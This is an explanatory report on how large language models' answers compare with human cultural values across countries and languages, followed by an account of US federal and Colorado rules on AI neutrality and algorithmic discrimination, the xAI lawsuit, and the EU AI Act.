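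In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on this map. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, in the secular and self-expressive corner.

Newer studies cover many more models, including Chinese ones. For *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire about morality and 19 survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, the models' similarity scores were about 0.30 higher for Americans than for Chinese people, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models.

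A model's values can be closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people without resembling a typical American's. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. The models formed a tight cluster that matched no country, and most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Many were nearest to a rare type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearest to a more conventional type that values power and has little interest in stimulation, so "individualist" doesn't describe every model.

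### Does the language change the answer?

Asking models questions in another language changes their answers but hardly brings them closer to the opinions of the people who speak it. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. They measured the distance between each model's answers and those of local people on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4, the distance was 0.337 in English and 0.341 in the local language. For Qwen3, a Chinese model, it rose more, from 0.311 to 0.345.

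The models can predict local opinion better than these answers suggest. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict how someone from the country would answer, the distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270. The biggest improvement was on religion, at 0.38 on a similar scale, so GPT-5.4's ordinary answers about religion must have been at least that far from local people's on average. This is the best current evidence that models are secular by default. However, it's unclear what a truthful chatbot should say when asked in a survey how important God is in its life.

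Written answers show the same pattern. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write passages for, against and about 14 topics in 16 languages. They measured where each model's "neutral" passages fell between its passages for and against. Language affected this position about five times as much as the choice of model did, but the wording of individual prompts affected it far more than either. The shifts between languages matched the World Values Survey no better than chance. Some of them may come from the particular translations, since the researchers used only one per language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) likewise found that models' judgements of moral dilemmas vary by language without consistently following native speakers' values.

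### The complaint about secular individualism

Religious, conservative and non-Western critics complain that chatbots present one moral outlook as neutral. Suppose a woman asks whether to accept the husband her parents have chosen. A chatbot might tell her that the decision is hers and that she should think about what she wants. Many people would consider this obvious. Others believe that duties to parents, God or the community come first, and for them the chatbot has already answered the most important question, which is whether the decision is hers. Adding that "some religious traditions disagree" doesn't help much, because it presents a duty as one more option for her to weigh.

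Developers build in some of this outlook. One trait Anthropic has used in training refers to "my core value of allowing humans free choices" on high-stakes political questions, which is a liberal value in the broad sense.

Critics outside the West can also object that models treat countries unequally, which doesn't require disagreeing with liberalism. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models to analyse imaginary violations of international law, then swapped the names of the attacking and attacked countries. All seven treated pairs of countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontroversial pairs.

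Defenders of liberal norms mainly reply that a religious critic who asks a chatbot to respect believers is relying on those norms. They argue that rights protect whoever is in the minority, whether a Muslim in Xinjiang or a devout Christian in a secular city. Stray and colleagues draw on Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose rules without knowing what position in society they will occupy. Someone who might belong to a small sect has good reason to want religious freedom.

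The surveys also support this reply because a country's "values" are often just an average. Zhang and colleagues sorted people into five types and found that countries differ mainly in how many people of each type they have. Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese answers to the morality questionnaire were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. A model that followed these average "Chinese values" would misrepresent many Chinese people.

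But the reply justifies only some of what chatbots do. Equal rights are a good reason for a model to refuse to help someone hunt down people who have left their religion, but not a reason to treat personal preference as the starting point for advice about marriage. A model could discuss the decision in terms of the woman's own faith, if she wanted that, and still tell her that the law lets her say no.

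### Four remedies

A single even-handed model would give people with opposing views a source they could all trust. The results on balanced answers suggest that this is possible for American disputes about values. But everyone could end up with one company's idea of balance, including its blind spots. The model may also be inconsistent, since what counts as neutral in its answers can shift with the language used.

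**Models that users can adjust** would suit the woman in the example, who could ask for advice from within her tradition. They could also become echo chambers. A setting the user chooses is safer than one the model infers. When Wedgwood and colleagues told models only which country the user came from, three models' answers moved towards local opinion and Qwen3's moved slightly away from it. Earlier research found that such cues can produce stereotypes.

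**Many competing models** would let users compare answers or pick a model they trust, as they do with newspapers. So far, competition has produced less variety than one might expect. Chinese and American models gave similar answers about morality, and all 11 models in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change. Three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi were worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini at predicting local opinion. Users would also need to know each model's leanings, which Fisher and colleagues suggest showing on a label like those on food.

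**Publicly chosen rules** would take the decision away from companies, but a majority could use them against a minority. The approval figures above show how. Suppose that 90% of a community is liberal and that it adopts whichever answer has the highest average approval. The one-sided liberal answer scores

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.72,

and the balanced answer scores

0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.69,

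so the one-sided answer wins. The equal-approval rule would choose the balanced one, because it gives both sides the same weight whatever their size. That protects the minority, but only if someone has listed it as a side, and it gives a tiny extremist group as much influence as everyone else.

A country could combine these remedies by setting a short list of facts and rights that every model must respect, and leaving the rest to users and competing developers. This would limit both the echo chambers and the power of majorities. Agreeing on the list would be the hardest part. The Universal Declaration is an obvious place to start, but it includes the freedom to change one's religion, which some of the critics reject.

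## What US law now demands of AI developers

The federal government has demanded that the AI models it buys have no political slant, and Colorado has passed a law to stop AI from discriminating. The United States has no list of facts and values that every model must respect. xAI and the Justice Department say Colorado's law forces developers to distort their models, and critics say much the same about the federal rules. Both governments have since softened some of their demands.

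### The order on "woke" AI

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, controls what federal agencies may buy. It doesn't tell companies how to build models for anyone else. The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) limits agencies to language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
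- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

The neutrality principle bans only partisan judgments that developers encode intentionally, so it may not cover a lean that a model picked up from its training text. It also allows judgments that the user asked for or can easily find out about, so a developer can comply by publishing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

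The White House argues that Americans will increasingly rely on AI to learn and get information, and that a built-in agenda makes the answers worse. One of its examples is a model's answer that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It says the government, as a customer, has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. There is a good case for this, because voters of both parties would be paying for a benefits office's chatbot even if it served one party's voters better than the other's.

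Critics reply that the government is itself dictating a viewpoint. The order names DEI as the only dogma and mentions no right-wing equivalent. It defines DEI to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, so a model could break the rule by taking those ideas seriously. The rule could also affect people who never deal with the government, because developers often sell much the same model to everyone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a large customer can put on a developer.

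A government can choose what its own chatbots say, much as it chooses what it prints in its leaflets. The critics' objection is stronger if agencies mark a model down for discussing ideas that officials dislike than if they only check that it serves both sides equally.

### What sellers have to provide

The budget office answered that question on December 11, 2025. Vought's memo repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI", which makes it more even-handed on paper. It divides the information that agencies can request into a required minimum and an optional extra:

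| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| The policy on acceptable uses | System prompts, and the kinds of output that filters block |
| A summary of the model's training, risks and test scores | The results and methods of the seller's bias tests |
| User guides | Details of any training done outside the United States |
| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | Changes made to comply with any other government's rules |

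The memo makes bias test results optional, so an agency can buy a model without seeing any. It also sets no passing score. Its one example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, which is how Anthropic tests even-handedness. By that standard, a model is neutral if it puts equal effort into each side, so it could discuss systemic racism at length and still pass.

Contracts should make compliance with the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate a contract for default if the seller refuses to fix a violation. Under Trump's order, the seller then also pays the cost of removing the model. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

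In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, issued its own contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency made several changes after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. The clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure their models to answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

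That demand is more realistic, because no developer can guarantee that a model will never give a slanted answer. GSA also capped what a contractor can owe for removing a model at 25% of the affected order's value.

But GSA kept the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government decides on. It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in a model's output.

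"Unsolicited ideological content" could mean a lecture on privilege in an answer about tax forms, or a sentence about discrimination in an answer about the history of housing. The choice of test matters as much as the definition. GPT-5.5, for example, looked far more one-sided in The Washington Post's 30-word test than without the word limit and style instructions. An agency that wanted to drop a model could probably find a test the model would fail.

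The Pentagon has kept the original language. In a memo dated October 20, 2026, its contracting policy chief told the armed forces that they must comply with the White House's directives, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The memo included three templates: a form for choosing how much information to demand from a seller, wording for requests for bids, and wording for contracts. Each part of the military can adapt them to the risk of each purchase. A developer may therefore have to promise "reasonable efforts" in a GSA contract and adherence to the "Unbiased AI Principles" in an Army one.

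### From customer to regulator

Trump's order said that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market. A year later, the FTC proposed something close to such regulation in a draft policy of July 1, 2026. The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the agency must show that a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important.

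The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the FTC's view that companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their AI systems will try to do what users ask. In that view, a company breaks this promise if it secretly trains a model to pursue some other goal. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes don't break the promise. Disclosing the other goal can also protect a company, as long as the disclosure is prominent enough to change what users expect and isn't buried in the terms of service.

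The theory is sound in simple cases. If a company advertised a chatbot as impartial but secretly trained it to favour one party, that would be false advertising. The theory is weaker when the FTC infers a promise of impartiality from general marketing about helpfulness. Fentonmiller (2026) objects in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the FTC does not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection, as evidence that free speech rights extend to new media.

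Civil liberties groups also object to the FTC's role. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. But the agency would still have to decide which answers are distorted. The firm also expects companies to argue that the draft doesn't clearly define words such as "accuracy" and "objectivity". The comment period ended on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

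### Colorado's first law

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about people's lives, such as jobs, housing and health care. SB 24-205 covered both developers, which make AI systems, and deployers, such as the employers and landlords that use them. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Deployers also had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's likely impact.

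Older civil rights laws mostly let people sue after they have suffered discrimination, while Colorado's law would have required companies to look for it beforehand. That matters with software because rejected applicants rarely know how a system treated other applicants.

The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and legislators later delayed it until June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the law. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, its first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

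### The free speech argument

xAI makes a chatbot, not a hiring tool, but a customer could use Grok to rank applicants. Its complaint, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises, makes six constitutional claims. The main one under the First Amendment is that Colorado would force developers to give up "objective truth-seeking" and promote the state's views on topics like racial justice.

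The argument is that deciding what a model will say is a form of expression, and that a developer that could be liable for unequal results has to change what its model says. On this view, because Colorado's idea of discrimination reflects a disputed view of fairness, the state is making developers express that view. Courts call this compelled speech, and the First Amendment generally forbids it.

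The first step is weakest when a model only produces a score, because the state is regulating what the ACLU describes as conduct rather than speech. It is stronger for a general-purpose model like Grok, because its writing about race could change along with its rankings.

xAI also argues that the law was too vague. According to Mealey’s' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, it complains that the act failed to define terms such as "historical discrimination" adequately and so invited arbitrary enforcement. The word "unlawful" partly answers this, since it ties the definition to existing discrimination law, which courts have interpreted for decades. It doesn't help a developer work out what "reasonable care" would require for a model with thousands of possible uses.

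xAI's free speech argument is awkward for the federal government because, if shaping a model's answers is protected expression, the FTC will find it harder to punish a company for making those answers lean left. The Justice Department based its own case on equal protection, so it didn't need to endorse xAI's argument.

### The equal protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts are very suspicious of any state rule that makes people's treatment depend on race. The Justice Department argues that Colorado's act would have had an effect similar to that of racial quotas, though it didn't require them. The act required deployers to watch for unequal results and correct them, even if no court had found anything unlawful. Because almost any system produces some disparity, the department argues, companies would adjust their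 software until results were equal across groups, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

The act also exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI and the Justice Department say that Colorado thereby banned discrimination against some people and permitted it against others. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal".

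The exemption was narrower than that quotation suggests. It covered the use of AI for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" with those aims, as when an employer advertises jobs more widely. A state exemption also could not have legalised anything that federal civil rights law forbids. But the exemption was probably the easiest part of the act to attack, because it made the legality of a practice depend on whether the state favoured its purpose.

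A ruling that accepted the Justice Department's argument about calibration could also threaten protections much older than Colorado's. Federal law on disparate impact has put pressure on employers to check their results by race since 1971. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the Supreme Court would sooner or later have to decide whether that law is compatible with equal protection.

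Civil rights groups answer that correcting a biased tool removes discrimination rather than adding it. The act called for reasonable care but didn't specify a method, so companies could have dropped irrelevant requirements without adjusting anyone's score by race. The Justice Department predicts that companies would have adjusted the results instead.

Colorado has not yet had to answer either argument in court. Its attorney general agreed to pause the case before his answer was due.

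### Where the lawsuit stands

On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Colorado not to enforce the act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The order also protects companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the ruling.

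The pause may not protect companies other than xAI. The judge's order isn't limited to xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Colorado's law "won't be enforced" until the court rules. But the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce it against xAI. Other companies would take a risk by relying on the broader reading.

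By mid-November the court had not ruled on anything of substance, and the only new docket entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI may have little left to challenge, because Colorado replaced the law in May 2026.

### The replacement

The new law, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with the required risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls these "important safety and testing requirements" and notes that removing them may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, campaigns for stronger privacy laws.

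What remains is mostly a set of rights for individuals. Suppose that a landlord in Denver uses software to score prospective tenants and turns a woman down:

1. The landlord must have given notice that it uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. After the rejection, it must explain the decision in plain language, including the part the software played. It has 30 days to do so.
3. She can ask how to correct wrong information about her, such as an eviction that never happened. She can't demand a correction of the score itself, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores.
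4. In some cases she can have a person review the decision and reconsider it.

This would help someone who was "denied by an algorithm" without a reason, but it does little about discrimination against a group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another, all 65 people it rejects from the second group could receive truthful explanations, and none would learn about the gap. The impact assessments, which the new law no longer requires companies to make, might have revealed it.

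Federal and state civil rights laws still prohibit discrimination in hiring, lending and housing, whether or not a company uses software. People can still bring disparate impact claims, as Derek Mobley has against Workday, but they have to suspect discrimination, obtain the evidence and pay for a lawsuit. Federal agencies are unlikely to investigate or sue on their behalf, because Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed them to give disparate impact cases low priority.

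SB 26-189 does help settle who pays when someone wins such a case under Colorado's existing discrimination law. In *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) explains that developers and deployers share liability according to their fault. A developer is liable only if the customer used the system as intended and the system materially influenced the decision. If a court found a developer 30% at fault for $100,000 of harm, the developer would owe $30,000. A software company in Workday's position could no longer rely only on the defense that its customer made the final choice.

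People can't sue under the new law itself. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

### Which decisions count

The new Colorado law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, and much of the argument over the state's draft rules is about what that phrase means. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, are narrower. They apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules wouldn't apply if a recruiter understood a tool's scores, weighed them against the rest of each application and had the authority to overrule them. Colorado's probably would if the score affected who got the job.

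California's test would give companies a reason to put a person in charge of the final decision. That safeguard looks weak, because people readily followed a biased AI's hiring advice in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Colorado's broader test avoids the problem but covers many more companies, including small businesses and charities that California exempts. When California's rules apply, they offer people more than Colorado's do, because a business must generally let them opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result.

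The US Chamber of Commerce and the privacy group EPIC both object to Colorado's draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the Chamber that businesses need at least a year to prepare. Weiser's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding and that the department hasn't defined those words. At the public hearing on October 26, a lawyer for EPIC argued that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

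### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state AI laws, but efforts to get it to do so had failed by the time the Justice Department joined xAI's suit. One proposal would have banned state AI regulation for ten years. Polis supported it, while Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed it.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides them (Executive Order 14365). A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so both plans depend on persuading judges.

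The FTC starts from the rule that a state can't require what federal law forbids. It concludes that if changing a model's output to reduce disparities deceives users, federal law overrides a state law that requires the change. The draft policy singles out Colorado's legislation, including its revised law. Arnold & Porter suggests this is because the rule on shared liability could still push developers to alter their models.

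This reasoning has a gap, because the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims. A developer could therefore reduce the disparities, tell users that it has done so, and obey both state and federal law. The FTC could fall back on a looser rule, under which a state law must also give way if it obstructs a federal law's purpose, but it would then have to show that disclosure doesn't work well enough in practice.

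The two demands conflict less than either side claims. A company that finds a useless requirement in its hiring tool, removes it and says so should satisfy Colorado without deceiving anyone. The risk is greater for developers of general-purpose models, who may not be able to predict or describe everything a change in training will do. A federal agency can also ask them to list any changes they made to comply with a state's rules, which discourages them from making such changes. Brown (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* that civil rights advocates warn the new federal policies could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI at all.

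### The European Union's bans

The United States has no general federal law with bans like those in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a single law that addresses both discrimination and persecution. Since February 2025, the act has prohibited systems that use people's faces or other body data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. It also bans certain kinds of social scoring, and live facial recognition by police in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people. But the act makes a large exception for systems used only for military or national security purposes.

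For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the AI Act imposes a duty similar to the one Colorado has dropped. Developers must check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They may process data on race when strictly necessary to find and correct a bias, which is similar to the attention to demographics that the Justice Department objects to in Colorado.

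Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Monitaur, which sells software for managing AI risks, refers to a 16-month delay, which would move the date to December 2027. The bans already apply. The act has no counterpart to Trump's neutrality principle or to China's rules on political content, so a chatbot in Europe may lean left or right as long as it breaks no other law.
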